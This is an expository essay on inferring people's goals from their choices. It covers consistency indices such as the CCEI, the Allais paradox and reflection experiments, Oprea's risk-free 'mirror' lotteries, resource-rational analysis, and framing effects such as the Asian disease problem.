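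*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the CCEI by interpreting it more carefully in terms of cost. If utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, both of the woman's original bundles are worth 8. At either week's prices, she could have reached 8 for $8, so she overspent by 20% of her budget each time. Under any other utility function that rises with more fruit, at least one of her purchases was at least as inefficient. The score therefore measures how inefficient her worst purchase looks under the most favourable utility function. Echenique recommends this wording, but it doesn't mean that she actually has that utility function.

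Echenique's other objection is more damaging for anyone who wants to learn about goals. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. One set leads them to spend 90% of their money on the first good, and the other leads them to spend 90% on the second. Alice has the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every time. With the prices in Echenique's example, both score 0.8 on the CCEI, even though an observer could predict Alice's next purchase fairly well by assuming her usual tastes. Echenique concedes that a related example is a problem for the money-pump index too. A simpler measure, the Houtman-Maks index, does distinguish the two shoppers. It counts the largest number of choices that satisfy GARP together, which is nine out of ten for Alice and five for Bob.

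### Does inconsistency cost anything?

Choi and colleagues also had data on the Dutch households' wealth. Their main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person who mostly handled the finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% across their main analyses, and it hardly changed when they controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. The association was also statistically significant with the Houtman-Maks index, but only marginally significant with Hal Varian's index.

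The findings in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* seem hard to reconcile with this. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for evidence that breaking rules of coherence makes people worse off and found very little. None of 107 articles on money pumps reported anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular choices among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether reversals cost people money. Three of these were the money-pump experiments by Chu and Chu and by Cherry and colleagues, and in the fourth the reversals became less costly but no rarer. Arkes and colleagues also appealed to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers and received ten suggested studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look. They caution that this lack of evidence is not evidence that incoherence is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the question too obvious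 to test.

They also describe results that point the other way. In one study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with accuracy. In another, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more than those who didn't. But these studies tested different rules from GARP, so they don't directly contradict the Dutch result.

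Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Arkes and colleagues ask whether violations cause losses. The Dutch study found that people who commit more violations in an experiment tend to be less wealthy, which could be true even if violations never cost anyone money. The choices in the experiment can't have caused the difference in wealth, since nobody could win more than €25. Choi and colleagues themselves treat the score as a sign of a broader ability to make good decisions. They found, for example, that high scorers were more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law favours.

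Consistency itself may not affect wealth. People who are careful with numbers may do well both in the experiment and in their finances. The panel's data offer some support for this explanation, since each extra correct answer on a three-question test of the tendency to think twice was associated with about 12% more wealth, and including that test somewhat weakened the association between consistency and wealth. Wealth might also improve consistency scores, if people with savings have more practice at dividing money between uncertain prospects. Controlling for more variables can make some of these explanations less likely, but it can't show whether becoming more consistent would change someone's wealth. To find that out, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group in consistent choice and follow their finances for years.

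Choi and colleagues found no sign that the stricter mirror-image score added anything to the ordinary CCEI in predicting wealth. This is another reason for doubt, because the stricter score also penalises obviously bad bets and so might be expected to predict wealth better if people lost money by pursuing it badly. The researchers suspect that it is a noisier measure of the same ability. A person who always chooses blue gives up winnings but is perfectly consistent, so at least some costly mistakes don't involve incoherence.

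If the CCEI measured a general ability, people who scored high on one kind of spending should also score high on others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They scored the consistency of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months, then had the same people divide money between two risky accounts. The two scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores were moderately correlated across three tasks involving risk, sharing money with others, and food, so consistency does carry over between experimental tasks.

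This may be partly because supermarket records are messier. Discounts, seasons and the time of day affected how consistent the purchases were, and a shopper whose children come home for the summer may look inconsistent when only her circumstances have changed. Even so, Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one. If so, a low score in an experiment with coloured accounts is weak evidence that a person has inconsistent preferences about food.

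## The Allais gambles: preference, mistake or cost of thinking

A shopper can satisfy GARP and still break independence, the axiom that lets an observer treat her choices between gambles as maximising expected utility. The best-known violations come from two choices that Allais devised in the early 1950s. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* uses a version in which the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, each with nothing otherwise. People generally take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

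Both answers seem sensible. A certain million is a lot to put at risk, while in the second choice the player will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize. But no utility function over amounts of money allows both. Since the scale is arbitrary, let nothing have a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and call the utility of $5 million v. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain million only if

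1 > 0.10v + 0.89, which means that v is less than 1.1.

She takes the chance of $5 million in the second choice only if

0.10v > 0.11, which means that v is more than 1.1.

The conflict is easier to see if a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
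| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the player takes. Independence requires her to ignore them and decide by the first eleven tickets. Those tickets offer the same payoffs in both choices, so she should take the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

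### Caring about risk itself

Allais thought the common answers were reasonable and the axiom was wrong. In his view, a person may care about how an option's possible outcomes are spread as well as about each outcome. The safe option in the first choice guarantees a million, and a person can see that guarantee only by looking at all the groups of tickets together.

The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this idea into a formal theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If each weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives the gains less weight than that.

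Suppose a woman weights each chance by its square, and that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The certain million is worth 1 to her. The risky alternative gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million, which contributes 0.99² × 1, or 0.9801. It also gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, which adds another unit of utility and so contributes 0.1² × 1, or 0.01. The total is 0.9901, so she takes the certain million. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1, or 0.0121, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2, or 0.02. She takes the chance of $5 million, as most people do.

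Regret could produce the same answers. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing knows the decision cost her a million, whereas someone who wins nothing in the second choice would probably have lost either way. If winning nothing with that regret is a different outcome from winning nothing without it, as Broome's reluctant mountaineer might argue, expected utility can fit the choices again.

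If either account is right, the Allais pattern isn't evidence that a person lacks a goal. The woman in the example wants money and dislikes risk, and an observer who has worked out her weights can predict choices he hasn't seen. She would give up a certain million for a single chance of $5 million only if that chance were above about 71%, because 0.71² × 2 is just over 1. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would accept any chance above 50%.

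### Savage changes his answer

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, Allais put two choices of this kind to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage had come to present a theory of rational choice whose axioms included a version of independence, but he gave the common answers, which violated that axiom. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how he responded.

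In his 1954 book, Savage said that he still felt drawn to his original answers. But he had since pictured the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, and noticed that his decision made no difference if one of the last 89 was drawn. So he asked himself what he would want if he knew that one of the first 11 would be drawn. He preferred the safe prize to a ten-in-eleven chance of the larger one, so he concluded that he should take the safer option in the second choice too, and wrote that in changing that answer "I have corrected an error."

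Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning is coherent. He found a way of looking at the gambles that gave him a preference, and that preference happened to satisfy the axiom. He didn't start from the claim that rational people must obey it. But they deny that his example supports economists who treat a violation of the axiom as proof of an error and then try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. The axiom can show that two answers conflict, but not which one to change.

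This is a serious gap for an observer who wants to know what Savage valued. Savage kept his first answer and changed his second, which implies that the larger prize was worth less than 1.1 times as much to him as the smaller one. Keeping the second answer and changing the first would have implied that it was worth more than 1.1 times as much. Both corrections make his choices coherent, but they lead to opposite conclusions about his utilities.

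Savage was also an unusual subject, since he had a theory to defend. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test that works for anyone. He defines a person's behaviour as rational for her if she doesn't want to change it after somebody shows her an analysis of it. Under this definition, experiments can test whether the Allais pattern is a mistake.

### Do other people change theirs?

Slovic and Tversky ran such an experiment in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a pair of Allais choices with imaginary money. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

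This result was easy to doubt because the study had 29 people and no real prizes. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later used the same method with 147 people and paid each for one randomly drawn choice. Before reading any argument, 60 people broke the axiom. They were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which is to gamble in the first choice and play safe in the second. Afterwards, 61 broke it, of whom 50 showed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse.

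The number of people who broke the axiom hardly changed, although many individuals changed their answers. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, but 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to the Allais pattern after reading the argument for that pattern. Among people who began with the Allais pattern, 17 kept it and 16 switched to obeying the axiom. The reverse pattern mostly disappeared, perhaps because nobody had offered an argument for it.

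Participants who wanted to please the experimenter might have followed whichever argument they were given. That can't be the whole explanation, because Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's only 36%. But each person read only one argument, so the experiment is better evidence that both have some appeal than that either would persuade people who had heard both. It also shows that reflection doesn't always make a group more coherent. Violations went in both directions before reflection and mostly in one direction afterwards, so choices that had looked like noise came to look like a systematic preference.

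Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by a different method. They first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They drew each rule as a pattern of coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and their answer could affect their pay. The rules included transitivity, independence and four other axioms, along with the opposite of each, such as a rule that picks C over A for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C. Nobody has a good reason to want the opposite rules, so the number of people who accepted them shows how many will accept any rule an experimenter offers.

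On average, about 85% of participants accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the axioms when choosing between them. Participants who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

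Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each person the rules she had accepted next to the choices that broke them. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The main results were:

| Rule broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
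| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule, or changed both.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit a rule she had accepted. By that standard, about half of all violations were mistakes, including two thirds of the transitivity violations. This agrees with what Tversky's students said about their own circular choices.

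The evidence for independence is much weaker. People left nearly half of those conflicts alone, and the pattern of revisions for independence didn't differ significantly from the pattern for its opposite. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the two patterns were almost identical. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations and dropped it in 24%, compared with 31% and 22% for the opposite rule. If people are as willing to revise their choices for a senseless rule as for a sensible one, the revisions are little evidence that independence appeals to them. Some people may have revised their choices only because they deferred to a rule on a screen or didn't understand it. However, more people initially accepted independence than its opposite, 75% against 25%, so the axiom evidently appealed to them in the abstract.

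The online participants also took a test of the tendency to think twice, similar to the one in the Dutch study of household wealth. High scorers gave up the independence axiom about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%), while low scorers changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36% against 17%). High scorers should have favored the axiom if violating it were simply a mistake that careful thought removes.

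The working paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by what participants see. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged an axiom in the abstract before encountering it in practice, while the people in Osnabrück read arguments about choices they had just made. The methods could easily give different answers. "Ignore what the options have in common" sounds harmless as a general rule, but may not when it means ignoring most of a guaranteed million.

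A fair number of people give up the Allais pattern when they see the conflict and a fair number keep it, so neither experiment supports the claim that the pattern is always a mistake or always a considered preference. An observer has to go back and ask to learn which kind of person he is dealing with, because the original choices alone don't show it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, recommend something like this for measuring attitudes to risk. They confront people with their conflicting choices and use the reconsidered answers as a better guide to what people want.

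### Taking the risk out of a gamble

If some people break independence without wanting to, something other than their attitude to risk must be responsible. They may find gambles hard to evaluate. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) by removing the risk from gambles while keeping the arithmetic.

He used simpler gambles than Allais's that show a related pattern. Psychologists usually explain this pattern by supposing that people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. The research blog Data Colada gives the example of paying more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100. The same weighting could explain the Allais choices. If the step from 99% to certainty feels much bigger than the step from 10% to 11%, people will pay a lot for the first and little for the second. Kahneman and Tversky built this idea into prospect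 theory, their influential account of how people choose between risky options.

Oprea described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box opened at random. The version Oprea called a deterministic mirror paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The screens and the sums of money were otherwise almost the same. Participants went down a list of fixed payments that rose in steps of $1 and marked the lowest one they would take instead of the boxes.

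Someone might reasonably price the lottery at $18 because she dislikes risk. But the mirror contains no risk, so anyone who likes money should value it at $22.50, and a lower price can only be a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. They made the usual errors with the lotteries, overpricing small chances of winning and underpricing large ones, and doing the reverse for losses. They made nearly the same errors with the mirrors, which carried no risk. Added up over the tasks, the pattern was 97% as strong for the mirrors as for the lotteries.

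Oprea also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. He asked how large a prize people would need to accept a 50% chance of winning it and a 50% chance of losing $10 or $15. With lotteries, people acted as though a lost dollar counted 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar won. With mirrors, the effect was about 80% as strong, even though nobody who demanded a large enough prize could lose anything.

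People who made large errors with lotteries also tended to make large errors with mirrors. The correlation was 0.68 for the overall size of a person's errors and 0.62 for errors in the usual direction. If the usual pattern came entirely from feelings about risk, people would show it with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Oprea concludes that most of what looks like an unusual taste for risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value. He adds that asking people to state a price directly, instead of using the list, changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

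Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the participants were confused. In their reanalysis, 75% of the participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions. This group's answers were very noisy, and they chose options that were plainly worse than the alternative 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. According to Banki and colleagues, this group produced the match between lotteries and mirrors, while the other quarter mostly priced the mirrors correctly.

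Confusion could produce the usual pattern because prices can't fall below $0 or rise above $25. Suppose that three quarters of people price a mirror correctly and the rest pick a number in that range at random, which averages $12.50. With 10 winning boxes, the correct price is $2.50, but the average answer will be 0.75 × $2.50 + 0.25 × $12.50, or $5. With 90 winning boxes, the correct price is $22.50, but the average answer will be $20. The group then appears to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even though no individual in it does so. A participant who mistook the mirror for another lottery would also price it like a lottery.

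Some of Oprea's other results count against confusion as the whole explanation. He found similar patterns among 113 university students who had more training and higher stakes, and among people who saw the mirrors before any lotteries. The comprehension errors are also hard to interpret, since people who find the boxes difficult to value may also find the instructions difficult to follow. Excluding participants who made these errors removes confused people, but it may also remove the people whom Oprea's explanation is about. But if the effect depends mostly on people who misread the task, it isn't a reliable measure of how hard ordinary gambles are to value.

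Even if Oprea is right, prospect theory could still describe how people choose between gambles. His results cast doubt on the further claim that the theory's weights are part of what people want. They bear only indirectly on the Allais choices, because a person could overvalue small chances by mistake and still have a good reason to prefer a guaranteed million.

### Thinking as an expense

Oprea defines complexity as the effort of carrying out the procedure that would solve a problem properly. If that takes enough effort, a sensible person will use an easier but worse procedure. The American social scientist Herbert Simon made this point in the 1950s, when he objected that economists credited people with more knowledge and computing power than anyone has. In his view, people have bounded rationality, meaning that they choose with limited time, memory, attention and computing power. He suggested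 that they often satisfice, taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

A man looking for a flat might accept the first one he sees that costs less than $1,200 a month and is within half an hour of his office. If two flats qualify, he takes whichever he sees first, so his choices can look inconsistent to someone who doesn't know the order. But an observer who knows the order and his two conditions can predict each choice, and the conditions show that he wants cheap rent and a short journey.

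Simon's account leaves open why the man set his limit at $1,200, or why he uses a limit at all. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a way to answer such questions, which they call resource-rational analysis. They consider the procedures that a mind with given limits could use, and look for the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the computing it takes.

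They don't assume that people work this out each time, which would itself take time and effort. Evolution or experience may have given people procedures that do well by this measure. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have explained anchoring this way. If a person reaches an estimate by adjusting from a starting number in small steps, each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before. Eventually another step isn't worth the time, so the person stops with an estimate that is still too close to the starting number.

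A biased shortcut can leave a shopper better off than careful calculation. Suppose a woman buys coffee in large or small packs. On four trips out of five the large pack is better value, but on the fifth it costs her 50 cents more for the same amount of coffee. Working out which is cheaper takes half a minute of arithmetic, time and trouble she values at 20 cents. If she always takes the large pack, she loses an average of 10 cents a trip. Always doing the arithmetic would avoid that loss but use up 20 cents' worth of effort each trip. The shortcut therefore leaves her 10 cents a trip better off, even though its errors all favor the large pack.

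Now consider an observer who sees only that she buys the large pack every time. She might be saving effort, or she might like large packs. Say that she would pay t extra for a large pack because she likes it, and that the arithmetic costs her c. When the small pack is cheaper, switching to it saves her 50 cents but loses her t. Since this happens on one trip in five, the arithmetic is worth 0.2 × (0.50 − t) a trip on average. She sticks to her shortcut if that is less than c, which means that

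t > 0.50 − 5c.

What her purchases reveal therefore depends on what thinking costs her:

| Cost of the arithmetic | How much more than a small pack she must value a large one |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | More than 50 cents |
| 5 cents | More than 25 cents |
| More than 10 cents | Perhaps not at all |

To choose between these rows, the observer needs evidence about the cost of the arithmetic, which he can't get by watching more of the same purchases. He could time her, or find out how much she would want to be paid for half a minute of similar arithmetic. If the answer is 5 cents, he can infer from her bias that she values the large pack at more than 25 cents extra. He could also have the shop print the price by weight on every shelf, so that she doesn't need to do the arithmetic. A woman who was only saving effort would then buy the small pack on the fifth trip, while a woman who values the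 large pack at more than 50 cents extra would keep buying it.

Without such evidence, resource-rational analysis can fit any behavior. An observer can assign zero cost to whatever procedure a person uses, and assign every other procedure a cost greater than any choice could gain. Her procedure is then the best available by definition. This works for any goal the observer attributes to her, including wasting money. Shah's made-to-order utility function allows the same freedom, but in assigning values to outcomes rather than costs to procedures.

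Defenders of the approach can answer that data limit which costs of thinking they can assume. They can estimate these costs from response times or from performance on other tasks, and then check whether people think harder when the stakes rise or the task gets easier. Explanations that pass such checks deserve some confidence. But a researcher who sees a bias first and then looks for a cost that would justify it has shown only that such a cost could exist.

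Oprea's mirrors offer one way to measure how the effort of thinking affects people's answers. A mirror pays a known amount for certain, so someone who wants money should price it at that amount. The experimenter can attribute any other price to how she reached her answer. Suppose she prices the lottery with 90 winning boxes at $18 and its mirror at $20. The lottery pays $22.50 on average, and the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Her lottery price is $4.50 too low, but her mirror price is also $2.50 too low without any risk, so only the remaining $2 looks like dislike of risk.

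This subtraction assumes that she values both kinds of boxes in the same way. Three quarters of Oprea's participants did say they used identical or mostly similar strategies for the two. But risk may also make a problem harder to think about, in which case some of the $2 reflects a mistake too. And if she misread the mirror as a lottery, as Banki and colleagues suspect many participants did, some of the $2.50 reflects a real dislike of risk. The observer would then be subtracting part of the preference he was trying to measure.

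### Better choices that fit together less well

In the coffee example, thinking less saves effort but loses some accuracy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that agents with limited minds also face a trade-off between accuracy and coherence. Past a certain point, a change that improves their judgements and decisions can make those decisions less consistent with one another.

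His example is a car buyer who cares most about having an automatic gearbox, then about price, then about safety. If she follows that order strictly, she buys the cheapest automatic even when a much safer one costs a dollar more. Her choices are transitive but foolish. She can improve on this by ignoring price differences below $1,000 and deciding such cases by safety. Suppose she then compares three automatic cars:

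| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She takes A over B and B over C, since the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she takes C over A, and her choices form a cycle. This is Tversky's rule of thumb again. Thorstad recommends it because he thinks it leads to better purchases than another rule that is just as easy to follow, so his defense doesn't depend on saving effort.

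The buyer's incoherent choices also reveal more about what she wants. Under the strict rule, she would always take C, and an observer would have no reason to think from these choices that she cared about safety. Her choices under the improved rule show that she cares about both price and safety, and roughly how large the price difference must be before she ignores the star ratings.

Thorstad grants that one example doesn't establish a general trade-off, but he gives two reasons to expect one. First, an agent with many strategies can match them to many kinds of problem, but it will sometimes use different strategies on similar problems and get conflicting answers. Second, more complex ways of thinking are often more accurate, but they give irrelevant details more chances to affect the answer. He thinks this helps explain why humans are so incoherent despite being so good at solving problems.

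If he is right, incoherence doesn't show that a person reasoned badly, because avoiding it may have required her to make worse decisions. His reasons make this plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. An agent that has many strategies but applies them carelessly might also make just as many circular choices.

To tell the difference, an observer needs a standard for good decisions other than coherence. He can check judgements of fact against the world, but the natural standard for choices is whether they get the person what she wants. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, separates judging behaviour by whether it follows rules from judging it by whether it reaches the agent's goals, and warns that researchers don't always mean the same thing by a goal. An observer who doesn't yet know the goal can't apply the second standard directly.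 Thorstad can say that the car buyer's improved rule is better because he stipulates that she cares about safety. Someone who had only watched her buy cars would first have to find that out, perhaps by seeing what she does when two cars cost exactly the same.

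## Choices that change with wording and display

The two Allais choices offer different chances of winning, so a person may have a reason to treat them differently. Such a reason is harder to find when only the presentation of the options changes. A frame is a feature of the wording or display that leaves the options themselves unchanged.

### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes. Under the first, "200 people will be saved". Under the second, there was a one-third probability that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody would. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under the first programme,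 "400 people will die". Under the second, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would.

| Wording | Chose the certain programme | Chose the risky programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman considered the two problems effectively the same. No utility function over the number of deaths could favour the certain programme in one problem and the risky programme in the other. Each student answered only one version, so no student contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the certain programme to the risky one when the wording changed.

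Prospect theory explains the change by what people compare the outcomes with. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. In both cases, each further life affects them a little less than the one before. Suppose the strength of a student's feelings equals the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200 to her, or about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8, so she takes the certain programme. But losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as a loss of 2/3 × √600, or about 16, so she gambles.

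The effect is reliable, though probably smaller than it first appeared. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The difference between the wordings was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. If the two programmes were about equally popular overall, that is a gap of about 29 percentage points instead of 50. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and its size varied across samples no more than chance would explain. A contributor to *Commentaries and Rejoinder* on the study objected that repeating a single story provides little evidence of whether an effect extends to other situations or how large it usually is.

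Tversky and Kahneman also tested a problem in which most people's choices plainly got them less of what they wanted. They asked 150 students to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, which is $10 better whether they win or lose, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the combined amounts and odds for each pair, all of them chose the better pair.

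It seems fair to call the first group's choice a mistake, because we can be confident that they would rather have had the extra $10. We can be just as confident that the students in the disease problem wanted fewer people to die, and the framing effect gives no reason to doubt it. But an observer who had seen only one version of the problem would have misjudged how much risk they would take to pursue that goal.

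### Whether the two wordings mean the same

The students may also have understood the disease problem differently from the experimenters. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that people often use a number as a minimum. A man who says he has $20 for a taxi isn't denying that he has $25. Suppose a student takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and 250 on average. The certain programme is then better than the risky one, which saves an average of 200. If she also takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and 450 on average, the certain programme is worse than the risky one, in which an average of 400 die. She can agree with the majority both times simply by trying to minimise deaths.

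In experiments that Mandel published in 2014, most people read such numbers as minimums, and the framing effect vanished when he stated that the numbers were exact. But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect when they added "exactly" to the disease problem. Mandel's explanation may be right about some people, but it probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

The psychologist Craig McKenzie has argued that a speaker's choice of frame can convey information even when the numbers are exact. He and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and that listeners infer this from the wording. Similarly, an official who talks about the 200 people a programme will save may be hinting that she recommends it, and a student who takes the hint is responding sensibly to evidence. In the experiment the wording did not reflect a recommendation,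 since the researchers used both versions, but each student saw only one. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that a coin flip had decided the wording. Anyone whose choice still depended on the wording could not be relying on the speaker's judgement.

Both explanations make the choices coherent by redescribing the options, as Maurice did with staying home. But they also make predictions that could turn out false, unlike a theory that lets outcomes be redescribed without limit.

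The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that a person can rationally respond to a frame even when she knows that both frames describe the same thing. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description draws attention to real reasons that the other leaves in the background. In a hard decision, a reasonable person may need to consider both without a formula for combining them.

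Agamemnon still has to act, and his preferences between descriptions don't determine how. But an observer can learn from them that he cares about his daughter, his men and the gods, even though he has no settled ranking of the options. The case is weaker for the disease problem, since a life saved and a death prevented don't seem to give different reasons to act. If the numbers are exact and the wording carries no hint, the students' choices look much more like errors than Agamemnon's do.

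### Fruit at the front, cake at the front

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made a similar problem famous with the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, imagine a customer called Joe who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, and would pay a little extra for it each time. This raises the question of what Joe wants.

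The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to answer. They record each choice together with the set of options available, X, and the conditions of display, d, which they assume make no difference to how good the options are for the chooser. Let C(X, d) be whatever Joe is willing to choose from X under d. Then

x ranks above y if and only if y is never in C(X, d) when both x and y are in X, whatever d is.

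In other words, x ranks above y only if Joe never chooses y when he could have had x. Suppose the cafeteria also sells stale rolls, and he makes these choices:

| Available | At the front | Joe takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Cake |
| Cake and fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake and roll | Either | Cake |
| Fruit and roll | Either | Fruit |

Cake and fruit both rank above the roll, but neither ranks above the other, because Joe takes whichever is in front. If the cafeteria sold only cake and fruit, the rule would give no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel accept this result and leave open which of the two ranks higher.

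Their rule never ranks options in a circle, provided the observer has also seen what the person takes when all of those options are available. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone offered all three could not take A because C is available, B because A is available, or C because B is available. But he has to take something, so the three rankings can't all hold.

This is true however disorderly the person's choices are. Suppose one of Tversky's students chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. The rule keeps A above B and B above C, but it drops C above A because the student picked A when C was also available. The remaining ranking has no circle only because the rule removed it, so the absence of circles in such a ranking is no evidence that anybody has a goal.

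Noise is also a problem, because a single mistaken choice can leave no ranking that fits all the choices. An observer could allow choices to conflict with a ranking rarely instead of never, but would then have to decide how many conflicts to allow.

A customer who chooses by habit can do better on this test than one who wants particular foods. Someone who always takes whatever comes first in the alphabet gets a complete ranking of cake, then fruit, then the roll, because moving the plates never affects his choice. The rule doesn't give Joe a complete ranking. A ranking that has survived only changes of position is therefore weak evidence that the person cares about the food. To test that, the observer would have to change the labels too.

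### The preference behind the choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices a person made while his attention or grasp of the facts was impaired. If a pillar hid the fruit whenever the cake was in front, we could ignore those choices and rank fruit above cake. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes the stricter conditions that Bernheim later set for calling a choice a mistake. The person's understanding of the options must conflict with information he had, and he must be someone who would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. Joe sees both plates and knows what is on them, so we have no grounds for discarding either of his choices.

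Many economists go further and look for a purified preference, the one a person is supposed to have once errors of reasoning are removed. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This approach works well enough when nobody doubts what the person wants. Infante and colleagues accept it for households that overpay for electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The students who gave up $10 are a similar case.

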